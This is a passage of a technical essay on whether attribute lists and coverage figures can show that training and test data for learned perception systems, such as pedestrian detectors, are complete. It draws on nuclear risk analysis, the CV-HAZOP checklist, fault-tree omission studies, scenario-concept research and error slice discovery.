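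Now suppose that 0.08 of each 0.1 comes from a common cause, such as a gap in the ODD, that makes both miss the factor, and that omissions are otherwise independent. Both then miss the factor with probability about 0.0804, so the check exposes only 0.0196/0.1, or about 20 percent, of omissions. In general, if the shared part is s, both miss with probability s + (0.1 − s)²/(1 − s).

| Shared part of the 0.1 | Probability that both miss a factor | Share of the data's omissions that the list exposes |
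|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.027 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 47% |
| 0.08 | 0.080 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0% |

If 50 factors matter, the data and the list each miss five of them on average in every row of the table. If the list's omissions are independent of the data's, an average of half a factor is missing from both and goes undiscovered. With a shared part of 0.08, the average is four. An assessor who knew only how many factors the list misses could not distinguish these two cases.

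The usual extra care barely improves the result. If the team removes every separate slip from its list, leaving only the shared 0.08, the check exposes 20 percent of the omissions, up from 19.6. If the team instead halves the shared part to 0.04 and lets separate slips rise so that the list still misses one factor in ten, the check exposes 56 percent, because the list is wrong in different places.

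Hardware engineers face the same difficulty with common-cause failures. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of a fluid line with two open valves in parallel, which closes only if both valves fail. Multiplying the two small failure probabilities treats the failures as independent, and the result will be far too low if a single event can disable both valves. An omission likewise goes unnoticed only if the list and the data share it, and the 90 percent figure comes from the same kind of multiplication.

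### What a report of full coverage is evidence for

A report of 100 percent coverage is evidence that nothing important is missing from the attribute list only if teams are more likely to produce such a report when nothing is missing. The pedestrian team collects images until every cell is full, and an unlisted factor has no cell, so it can't delay the report. Suppose the team ends up reporting 100 percent with probability 0.95, whether or not the list lacks a factor. An assessor who thought there was an even chance that an unlisted factor existed should still think so after reading the report.

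One could object that careful teams are better both at filling cells and at writing lists. To allow for this, let the probability of full coverage be 0.95 when nothing is missing and 0.90 when something is. The assessor's probability that a factor is missing then becomes

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

It has fallen from 50 percent to 49. The report is still good evidence that the data include the listed conditions, because an empty cell would have prevented the report.

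A search for missing factors is different, because its result depends on whether there are any. If an assessor starts with a 50 percent probability that a factor is missing, and a search that would find it 90 percent of the time finds nothing, that probability drops to 9 percent. If the searchers share most of the team's blind spots and would find it only 20 percent of the time, the probability drops only to 44 percent. So the exception that Greenwell and colleagues make for an exhaustive search is reasonable, but it depends on who searched as well as how long they took.

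### The same dispute over nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers argued about incomplete lists in the 1970s. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely, but they had little direct evidence because no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff led a three-year project to calculate the probability. The project used fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace a fault forward to its possible consequences. The resulting Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the regulation of reactors. In its historical post *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC recounts that critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that it appointed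 an outside review in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis and colleagues praised the method and criticised its execution. They could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty, partly because it could not quantify common-cause failures. They agreed with the critics that it is "conceptually impossible" to be complete in a mathematical sense when constructing such trees, but thought analysts should be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. That standard is more useful, but listing further accidents does not by itself meet it, because it concerns how much risk the unlisted accidents contribute. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident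 that core melts were much rarer than experience already showed.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), by two engineers who defended this kind of analysis, presents the objection in its purest form. It paraphrases a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study without naming a critic. The critic says that a risk analysis is a list of scenarios and the real list is infinite, so any analysis is incomplete. The critic worries only about the scenarios nobody has thought of, and will therefore never be satisfied.

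Kaplan and Garrick accept the point but reject the conclusion that people should not build reactors. Any alternative also needs a risk analysis with the same limitation, so the limitation can't count against one option in particular. This is a fair reply to someone who demands completeness only of reactors. But the gaps can differ greatly in size. Many of the surprises from a technology in use for decades have already happened, and engineers have put them on the list. For a new kind of system, whether a reactor or a learned pedestrian detector, more of them are still to come. The reply also doesn't help an engineer who has claimed that a dataset is complete, because that claim is not about which option to choose.

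Kaplan and Garrick also proposed changing the list itself. They define risk as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Analysts who have thought of N scenarios add one more, sₙ₊₁, which contains everything not otherwise on the list. This "other" category makes the list logically complete. Kaplan and Garrick grant that this looks like a trick, but they answer that it turns a rhetorical question about things nobody has thought of into a quantitative one about what probability the extra category should have. Their evidence for that probability is the operating experience in which no such scenario has occurred.

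The "other" category prevents the analyst from assigning all the probability to known scenarios. But it leaves the damage, the third member of the triplet, blank, because nobody can estimate the damage from a scenario that nobody has described. The 1981 paper works out only the frequency.

An "other" category also works poorly when coverage is measured by counting cells. It can be an extra value of an attribute the team already has, such as an "other" posture that covers a person lying in the road, but if the attribute itself is missing, the team has nothing to count. In a safety case for a learned system, "other" therefore has to be an estimate of the remaining risk, separate from the coverage figure.

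The same paper tells a story about risk that also applies to absolute completeness. Some people in Los Angeles had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Asked whether it was risky to reach inside, the man would have said no, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said yes. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that attempts to pin down an "absolute risk" always end in somebody else's perceived risk. Absolute completeness has a similar problem. An assessor who shows that the pedestrian team forgot prams does so from a longer list, which may have gaps of its own. A pram that the detector misses is dangerous whether or not anybody has listed it, just as the snake was in the mailbox whether or not the man knew, but the assessor cannot see every such gap.

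Speaking to a conference of risk analysts 37 years later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out above all others. Most of his examples, however, are things that analysts know about and leave out, such as accidents that affect several reactors at once, the loss of roads and power around a site, and the steps by which operators recover. He blames regulations that don't require these and managers who are satisfied with meeting them. If he is right, much of the gap in a mature field comes from decisions about scope, and a critic who has the list can find those omissions without special foresight.

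### What a written list and sampled data contribute

The Reactor Safety Study set out its accident scenarios in writing, so critics could dispute specific parts of it. Lewis and colleagues, for example, were unconvinced by its finding that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added little to the risk. When an engineer says only that the data are extensive, critics have nothing so specific to dispute. A written list also has to be readable for critics to check it, and the same review called the study "inscrutable" and its peer review inadequate.

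An incomplete list can also correctly identify important risks. While building its trees, the study team found that a check valve problem was the main contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. The study also ranked minor upsets, small coolant leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk. The NRC had disavowed the study's executive summary, but according to another NRC history, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation. In that accident, a minor upset led to a leak through a stuck valve, and operators misread what was happening.

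An assessor can challenge a list more easily if it also records what was considered and left out. The safety case for the radioactive waste store states that the choice of scenarios "remains a matter of expert judgment" and describes how a panel chose them. Greenwell and colleagues count this as an omission of evidence, because the document does not mention the scenarios that experts suggested and the panel rejected, or why it rejected them. If the pedestrian team's list included the line "objects carried: considered, left out because the camera sees the legs", an assessor would have a specific claim to dispute. The assessor could also see which possibilities the team had never considered.

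The way a team obtains its data can also make the dataset less dependent on the attribute list. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish data from a process the engineers control from data they get by observing one they don't. In controlled trials the engineers choose the value of each feature in advance, so an unlisted factor enters the data only by accident. Ashmore and colleagues note that data from the system's own operation are relevant by definition, but operation is unlikely to supply everything a team needs.

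Sampled data can include things nobody planned for. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 is pushing a pram. Then 3,240 images of randomly chosen pedestrians would include six or seven prams on average, and the chance of having none is about 0.15 percent. If the team instead tells actors to walk, stand and run in each of the 108 cells, and nobody thinks of prams, there will be none, however many images the team takes. The six or seven images don't change the coverage figure, and they are well short of the 30 that the team requires for a listed condition. But somebody looking through the data may notice them, and the detector may fail on them in a test.

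Sampling from operation reduces the dependence but does not remove it. The team still chooses which roads and hours to sample based on the ODD, and a fleet that records only on weekday mornings will miss whatever happens at night. Rarity also makes a factor more likely to be missing from both the dataset and the list. A factor that appears with one pedestrian in 10,000 has a 72 percent chance of being absent from all 3,240 images, and the engineers writing the list are less likely to have seen it.

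## How much do people leave out when they write such lists?

Nobody has a complete list for a street to compare other lists with, so the evidence on what they leave out is indirect. For camera systems, most of it comes from a group at the Austrian Institute of Technology that spent a year writing a list of visual hazards and then compared real datasets with it.

### A year and 17 guide words

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, borrowed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), an established method of risk analysis in which experts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could depart from what its designers expect. They preferred it to fault trees because it works when analysts know little about the system at the start, and because it gives them prompts. It has five steps:

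1. *Model the system.* The group described computer vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along the way that causes a loss of information.
2. *Divide the model into locations.* There are seven: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
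3. *Choose parameters for each location.* The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters in all.
4. *Choose guide words.* Each of the 17 guide words names a kind of departure from what is expected. Seven are standard in any HAZOP, such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as". The group added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower".
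5. *Interpret every combination.* Experts ask what each guide word could mean for each parameter, what would follow, and whether that would harm the system's performance.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the medium gives fog, and "no" applied to the texture of an object gives a blank surface, on which an algorithm finds nothing to match between two pictures. At least three of the paper's contributors covered each location before the group compared and merged the results. Some combinations meant nothing to anyone and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries.

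The grid makes people consider combinations they would otherwise pass over. Zendel and colleagues report that it led them to interpretations that would have been hard to find without it, even at locations where few combinations made sense. This is their own impression, since they didn't ask a second group to write a list without guide words. Several people analysed each location, so the group could have obtained better evidence by counting the entries that only one person thought of, but it reported only the merged total.

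Somebody also had to write the list of 52 parameters, so it may be incomplete. Omitting a parameter also omits its 17 combinations, and nobody will notice them missing from the grid because it has no row for that parameter. The group was aware of this. A later account of the method, reprinted in Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), warns that an analysis with too few parameters for a location will probably have gaps.

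The model also makes some kinds of hazard easier to think of than others. A pram in good light is a hazard if the detector wasn't trained on prams, even though no information is lost between the pram and the camera. The nearest prompt in the grid is probably an object with "more" complexity than expected, so the analyst would have to think of the pram unaided.

### What three datasets contained

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo vision, in which an algorithm calculates distances by matching points between pictures from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged 552 irrelevant to the task and 289 relevant. For the other 106, they could not tell from the pictures. More than a quarter of the entries they had not ruled out therefore could not be checked by looking at the data.

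They then searched three widely used datasets for the 289 relevant hazards. Two come from the Middlebury benchmark and show indoor scenes, and the third, KITTI, shows roads. They counted a hazard as present if they found at least one example.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

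Even with no overlap, the three datasets together would contain only 167 of the 289 hazards, so at least 122 (42 percent) appeared in none of them. The missing hazards included many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources together. KITTI did best, which the experts attributed to its size and to having the least controlled scenes. It included motion blur and windscreen reflections, which people would be unlikely to stage.

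These figures show how much dataset makers leave out when they collect without a hazard list, but not how much the list itself leaves out. To test the list, the group checked whether its entries affect how algorithms perform. Annotators outlined the part of a picture in which each hazard appeared, and the group compared the error rates of six stereo algorithms inside the outlines with those over whole pictures. As a control, they measured errors in boxes of the same size placed at random.

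In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23, with an average of about 1.6. Error rates in the random boxes were much the same as in whole pictures, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable. Its correct distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with many of the same things as cameras, such as reflections and very dark surfaces. The scanner had measured only 37 percent of the outlined pixels.

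So the entries that the experts could find in the data describe real difficulties. This experiment could not show whether there are other difficulties that nobody listed. To find out, a researcher would have to start from the places where the algorithms fail and count how many match no entry. The annotators marked each hazard only once per dataset, so a failure outside the outlines might be an unlisted hazard or a second example of a listed one.

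### An "exhaustive" list that was not final

In the introduction to their 2015 paper, Zendel and colleagues propose using an "exhaustive checklist" to ensure that test datasets are complete. In the conclusion, they write that the list is not final and that they will add lessons from testing and from systems in use. Both statements can be sincere, because they had covered the whole grid. But someone who read only the introduction could think the list covered everything in the world.

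The word matters because of how the group hoped to use the list. In a short article in *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger suggest that engineers could test an algorithm on the right 100 kilometres instead of driving a million. Suppose a car meets some unlisted factor once in 20,000 kilometres on average. In a million kilometres it would meet the factor about 50 times. In 100 kilometres that engineers chose for other reasons, the chance of meeting it even once is about 0.5 percent. Selecting the kilometres greatly reduces the driving needed to cover listed hazards, but it also removes almost all the chances of meeting an unlisted one.

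Later descriptions of the list give larger totals. *WildDash*, a 2018 paper by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues on a road-scene dataset, puts the 2015 list at more than 1,000 entries, and Zendel's 2023 dissertation puts it at 1,470. If the experts had found some 500 more hazards after a year's work had seemed to exhaust the subject, the increase would be a good measure of how much they had missed.

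Most of the growth probably comes from counting rows instead of entries. In the 2015 paper, one entry could include several consequences. In a reader's annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, each consequence has its own row, so a light source behind the camera, for example, takes up four rows. Of the first 100 rows, 37 only add a further consequence to the situation in the row above, and four contain the word "MISSING" in place of a description, which leaves 59 separate situations. If the rest of the list is similar, 1,470 rows would describe about 870 situations, which is not far from 947. The first 100 rows may not be typical, though, because they all concern light sources.

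The rows marked "MISSING" are also useful. In one of them, for light sources whose positions form a regular pattern, the experts had a parameter and a guide word but no interpretation. Anyone who opens the file can see this gap and try to fill it, as with an empty cell in a dataset, but the grid has no such marker for a parameter that nobody chose.

### The same task with a shorter list

Two years after the first paper, largely the same group returned to stereo vision in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017). They had found that analysts read the same generic entry in considerably different ways when applying it to an actual task, so they wrote a list specifically for stereo vision, with one agreed description of what a picture must show for each entry. They started from about 750 generic entries, having set aside most of those that concern time, and dropped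 many more as out of scope. Of the 350 that remained, some were too extreme for the kinds of scene they had in mind and many were duplicates, so the finished list had 117 entries. They had also learned that such a list needs revising after its first use, because misunderstandings only come to light then.

In 2015, six experts found 289 relevant hazards for nearly the same task in the same source. The new list has 117, but it merged many entries that the first had counted separately, so the difference does not mean that 172 hazards were forgotten. It does greatly change what a coverage figure means. KITTI contained 76 of the 289 hazards, or 26 percent. On the new list, the KITTI data, by then two datasets instead of one, contained 14 of 117, or 12 percent. The counting rules had also become stricter, since a hazard now had to fill a reasonable part of the picture, for example a sixty-fourth,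 and have the correct distances available there. Coverage therefore fell by more than half because the list and the counting rules had changed, even though there were more pictures of the same kind of road.

At least two people examined each of the five groups of datasets in the 2017 study. They found 48 of the 117 hazards in at least one dataset and 50 in none. The analysts probably disputed or could not use most of the remaining 19. The missing hazards include a cloud of pollen or small leaves in front of the scene, a cleanly cracked lens, and dirt on both cameras in different patterns. None of these is unusual for a car that has been on the road for a few years. The datasets came from different laboratories, and two of the five groups were computer-generated scenes, so their makers could have included almost anything they thought of.

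The group deliberately dropped some entries from the list as too extreme. Garrick blames this kind of decision about scope for many gaps in risk analysis. The decision is easy to defend for a research checklist, but in a safety case an assessor would want to see which entries the group dropped and why.

For *WildDash*, the group adapted the generic list again, for software that labels every pixel of a road scene as road, car, person and so on. They wanted a separate test for every hazard, but real driving videos did not contain enough examples, and they often could not tell whether motion or poor focus had blurred a picture. They therefore merged the hazards into ten clusters, among them blur, overexposure, particles and windscreen. Each picture received a grade of none, low or high for each cluster.

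The "variations" cluster covers unusual forms of an object, which presumably include a person with a pram and every other odd-looking pedestrian or vehicle, so a dataset can have plenty of pictures graded "high" for variations and no prams. The *WildDash* labelling rules class auto-rickshaws as motorcycles, so a count of motorcycles would not show whether any auto-rickshaws were present. Ten clusters with three grades each would make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells, but the main test set has 141 pictures, so the group examined the clusters one at a time.

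The group also added 15 pictures that the software should refuse to interpret, such as an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill and an upside-down road scene. A system that marks these as invalid has some protection against things its makers did not list. By the time of his dissertation, Zendel no longer expected a list to be enough, and he writes that test data can never completely match the open world.

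### Do people notice what is missing?

Reviewing a list is, in principle, easier than writing one, because the reviewer only has to notice that something is missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

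People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent under "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had given those branches a total of about 39 percent, so the second group should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but they put 14 percent. A third group saw a diagram without the battery, the fuel system and the other engine problems. They should have put about 61 percent under "all other problems", but they put 23 percent.

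When the researchers removed the three branches from the second group's diagram, only about a sixth of the missing share turned up in the "other" category. For the third group, it was a little over a quarter. Participants spread the rest over the branches they could see. Car mechanics also gave the missing branches much too small a share. They must have known about batteries and ignition systems, but the diagram did not lead them to think of the missing causes.

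Given this result, analysts will probably make Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category too small if they judge its size themselves instead of relying on operating experience. The more they have forgotten, the larger the error will be. An engineer who judges that the pedestrian team's four attributes cover nearly everything is making the same kind of estimate.

The experiment did not measure how much people omit when they write a list from nothing, because its participants judged a diagram that someone else had drawn. The researchers also had no record of why cars really fail to start, so they used other participants' judgments of the full diagram as their standard, and those judgments may have been wrong. They removed causes that most drivers know, which makes the result more striking as a finding about attention but leaves open how people deal with causes that nobody knows yet.

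### Two teams, one process

In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber had two teams of hospital staff from the same British health service trust analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams used failure mode and effects analysis, a method related to HAZOP that both hospitals and factories use. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how easily staff would detect it.

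Only about 17 percent of the failures were common to both teams. Take this as a share of all the failures that either team named, and suppose that the two lists were about equally long. Each team then had about 58 percent of the joint list:

(1 + 0.17) / 2 ≈ 0.585

So each team missed about 40 percent of what the two teams knew together. They worked in the same organisation, on a familiar process, and followed a step-by-step procedure. Either list would probably have looked thorough to someone who had not seen the other.

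Part of the gap may come from wording. Two teams that divide a process into different steps can describe the same failure in ways that don't match, and a researcher has to decide which descriptions count as the same. Zendel and colleagues found how much this matters when they tried to get analysts to agree on entries that were already written down. Some failures that only one team named may also be too trivial to belong on any list. Both effects would make 40 percent too high. But the joint list leaves out any failure that both teams overlooked, which makes the figure too low. With only two teams and one process, nobody can tell whether 40 percent is too high or too low overall.

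The figure is similar to the one from the aircraft separation safety case, where the two reviewers agreed on four of 29 fallacies, or 14 percent. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the reviewers were judging an argument and the hospital teams were imagining failures.

Low agreement is worrying for anyone who relies on a single list, but it also means that a second team adds a great deal. If the two hospital teams had produced identical lists, that could have meant either that both were thorough or that both had the same blind spots, and there would have been no way to tell which from the comparison. Statisticians can use the size of the overlap to estimate how much both teams missed, but only if the teams' omissions are independent.

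## Does refining the list with data and model failures answer the objection?

Engineers rarely treat their first attribute list as final. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers are expected to keep refining the definition of the input space, and Zendel and colleagues found that their checklist needed revising after its first use. A defender of completeness claims can therefore reply that revision may close the gaps in a list over time. Whether it does depends on what each round adds. Engineers who reread their list without learning anything new will mostly agree with it, but a picture of something they had never considered could lead them to change it.

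### Trying to prove the list wrong

In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) study scenario concepts, which sort traffic into predefined categories, such as following another vehicle, for testing automated cars. They distinguish two properties that engineers often confuse, completeness and coverage. Completeness is a yes-or-no property of the concept, which is sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all the relevant driving situations. Coverage is a property of the data and comes in degrees, such as the percentage of a stated set that the recorded scenarios cover. The pedestrian team's 108/108 is coverage. Completeness as the paper defines it is close to absolute completeness, but limited to one use and one kind of system.

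To argue for completeness, Glasmacher and colleagues break the claim into smaller claims, state the opposite of each, and look for evidence that the opposite is true. If they find it, either the concept or the argument is inadequate, and if the evidence refutes the opposite, the claim stands. One of the smaller claims is that the concept defines all "base scenarios", the elementary encounters between the car and one other road user. The researchers use two kinds of evidence against the opposite claim, that some are missing. The base scenarios come from an ontology, a formal model of traffic concepts and their relations, so engineers can check that they have derived every meaningful combination from it. They can also check whether any recorded traffic fits no category.

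For the second check, they used inD, a dataset of 13,499 trajectories (the paths of individual road users) at four urban intersections in Germany. They wrote rules to detect each type of base scenario and found 59,253 instances, with at least one in every second of the recordings.

This is better evidence than the pedestrian team's observation that every image fits a cell, because the check could have failed. Glasmacher and colleagues insist on rules that describe each category positively. With a category such as "anything else", every scenario would fit and the check would be worthless. If the 59,253 scenarios were independent samples of traffic and an unknown type always left a gap, finding no gap would show with 95 percent confidence that unknown types make up less than about one scenario in 20,000. Neither condition quite holds. The samples come from only four intersections, which Glasmacher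 and colleagues call far from complete for any reasonable ODD, and an unfamiliar encounter could occur in the same second as a familiar one, leaving no gap.

The result also applies only to what the concept describes. Glasmacher and colleagues assume a system that reacts only to the movements of other road users, and they leave perception out. A woman pushing a pram follows much the same path as a woman walking alone, so engineers can't tell from the trajectories that prams are missing. Engineers can reasonably leave something out when they know that the system cannot respond to it. Glasmacher and colleagues give the example of radar, which can't detect colour, so a list without colours is not incomplete for a function that relies on radar. Engineers can exclude few things on these grounds for a camera-based detector.

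The ontology check is weaker because it shows that engineers have used every combination the ontology allows. That supports completeness only if the ontology is adequate, which is another claim in the same argument. Glasmacher and colleagues write that argument can expose inconsistencies and suggest plausible scenarios that the data don't yet contain, but that "unforeseen scenarios cannot be identified with argumentation" and need outside input. They add that a concept that is complete now may become incomplete as new types of road user and new road layouts appear.

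### Accident records as outside input

In Germany, a group of researchers and car-industry engineers has spent several years on an iterative process that combines expert knowledge with outside data. In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2021) aim to map the endless variety of traffic onto a finite, manageable set of items that explain how dangerous situations arise. The main items are criticality phenomena, which are factors associated with a higher combined risk to the people involved, such as occlusion, where one object hides another.

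*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop after several years of use. Engineers take a candidate phenomenon from experts or data and define it precisely enough to search for it. They estimate whether it goes with higher risk, and if it doesn't, they redefine or discard it. If it does, they draw a graph of its causes and effects and test the graph against recordings and simulations. The graph for reduced friction, for example, includes weather, time of day and the road surface. They then move on to the next phenomenon. They stop when they have explained all the phenomena in the data, according to Neurohr's 2021 slides, *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*.

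The method rests on the assumptions that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable, and that relevant phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information. A critic would dispute both. Neurohr and colleagues call their evidence for these assumptions "non-conclusive", and offer it only for highly automated passenger cars that use cameras, radar and lidar in German urban areas.

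Part of that evidence comes from GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed accidents. Experts had listed 166 phenomena relevant to human traffic. Researchers searched for them in 15,417 urban accidents involving a passenger car and could identify 116. They could not use the records to support or refute the experts on the other 50, or 30 percent. The records were informative about the phenomena they did cover. For example, in an earlier count of 12,394 accidents, Neurohr found occlusion in 2,701, about 22 percent. But the researchers wrote each database query for a phenomenon already on the list, so the search tested whether listed factors matter and did not look for unlisted ones.

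The search could also reveal unlisted factors. A chart in the 2023 report shows how many listed phenomena occurred in each of about 13,000 accidents. In 94 of them, or 0.7 percent, none did, and someone could read those 94 files to look for factors the experts had overlooked. The small number is weak evidence that the list is complete, because some of the phenomena are very general. They include intersections and strong braking, and in 55 percent of the accidents the planned paths of road users crossed. If a driver failed to see a woman with a pram at an intersection, the accident would count as one with listed phenomena. The engineers could therefore answer yes to the stopping question while prams were still missing from the list.

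Accident records also mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers. A factor that confuses a camera-based detector but not a person will cause few accidents until such detectors are driving cars, so it will rarely appear in the records. Neurohr and colleagues write that phenomena that come from actual sensors and software can only be characterised for a specific implementation, by generalising from what engineers observe. Collecting more data of other kinds does not remove the list authors' influence either. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that when engineers extend their data, experts decide what to observe.

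### Why a curve goes flat

Engineers who can't prove a list complete can still check how fast it is growing. They go through their data in order, count the types found so far, and plot that number against the amount of data. The curve climbs steeply at first, when almost everything is new, and flattens as repeats become more common. This flattening is called saturation. A team using saturation as a stopping rule stops collecting data once more data add hardly any new types. Glasmacher and colleagues see clear saturation in inD, both for types of base scenario and for individual measurements such as the speed at which an object starts.

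If type i appears in a share pᵢ of the samples, the expected number of types in n independent samples is

Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the types that the classification scheme can tell apart. Types that the scheme merges have no separate terms in the sum, so they have no effect on the curve.

Suppose the pedestrian team photographs randomly chosen pedestrians and sorts them by posture. Sixty percent are walking, 30 percent are standing and 10 percent are running. One pedestrian in ten has an object with them, and there are 100 equally common kinds of object, so each kind appears with one pedestrian in 1,000.

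| Images | Postures found, of 3 | Kinds of object in the same images, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 63 |
| 3,240 | 3.0 | 96 |

The posture curve is flat by the hundredth image, but the first hundred images contain only about a tenth of the kinds of object. A team that listed only postures would see saturation and could reasonably stop there. It could plot the object curve only after deciding to record objects.

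Statisticians can estimate how much further such a curve will rise with a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples, estimates the probability that the next sample will be of a new type. After 1,000 images, about 37 kinds of object would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 3.7 percent. This matches the true probability, since about 37 kinds are still unseen and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in the next image. The estimate for postures is zero, which is also correct, but it applies only to postures.

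*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) gives the maximum number of scenario classes for a simple case. If engineers describe traffic by n yes-or-no features, none of which implies another, they get 2ⁿ classes. The paper's example has three features and therefore eight classes, and collecting more driving data cannot add a ninth.

A curve can also flatten because of where the data come from. Data from four intersections will eventually stop yielding new types, however much variety there is elsewhere. Glasmacher and colleagues say that the amount of data needed varies with the level of abstraction and the parameter, depending on the underlying distributions, and that engineers need the probabilities of the scenarios and a required level of confidence to judge whether the saturation is enough. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving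 Systems* (2024) sorts more than 200,000 scenarios from the highD dataset into ten categories and reports 100 percent coverage under certain conditions, but leaves the completeness of the data and the scenarios to future research.

Some iteration changes the dataset but not the list. *AXE* (2026), a technical report from a simulated-driving challenge, describes a taxonomy with six kinds of acceleration and braking, five kinds of steering and eight arrangements of surrounding objects, which make 240 cells. The engineers labelled every clip in one dataset, found the cells with few clips, and drew more clips for those cells from another pool. But the taxonomy has no cell for night or rain, so repeating this step would never reveal that a dataset had no night driving.

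### What the detector responds to

A trained detector reacts to properties of an image whether or not anybody has listed them. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers should make use of this fact. People describe an operating domain by road layouts, weather and types of road user, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and nothing ensures that the two group scenes in the same way. In one of their examples, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's software had kept changing its classification of her and losing her trajectory.

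Ryan and McDermid think that a more detailed domain description, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence. They propose that engineers use the human description to design the model, then examine the model to find out where it works. The engineers would take any gaps they find into account in the safety analysis, and would retrain the model only if a gap is serious and there is no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid also warn that the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are hard for a network.

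If this worked, it would answer much of the objection, because the information would come from the model and not from the people who wrote the list. But Ryan and McDermid's short position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. They see translating the network's internal numbers into terms that a safety analyst can use as a substantial challenge. Engineers also need inputs to examine a model with. SMIRK's filter rejected the construction worker, most likely because of his clothes, and the team could discover this only because it had pictures of him.

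### Grouping errors without labels

The most developed way to interrogate a model is to look for groups among its errors, a field that researchers call error slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task. A slice S is a subset of the data on which the model's average loss (a measure of its error) exceeds the average over all the data by some margin ε:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + ε

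The members of a group must also be coherent, meaning similar enough for a person to interpret the group. Without this condition, a program could satisfy the formula by putting all the errors into one group. The search needs data that was not used in training, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and leave few errors to group.

*HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches by when images are described. In the older approach, a program groups the failures by their embeddings, the numbers with which a network represents each image internally, and then a person or a captioning model describes each group. The grouping doesn't use an attribute list. If the pedestrian detector misses people with prams, and their images have similar embeddings, a person could look at the group and notice the prams. In the newer approach, a model first labels every image with attributes,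 and a program then searches for combinations of attributes with many errors. This search needs an attribute list beforehand, even if a machine wrote it.

In the 2025 paper *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, researchers chose the dimensions themselves and used a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) to label each pedestrian on those dimensions. They left out smaller pedestrians, partly because size is so strongly linked to performance that it could dominate the search and hide anything new.

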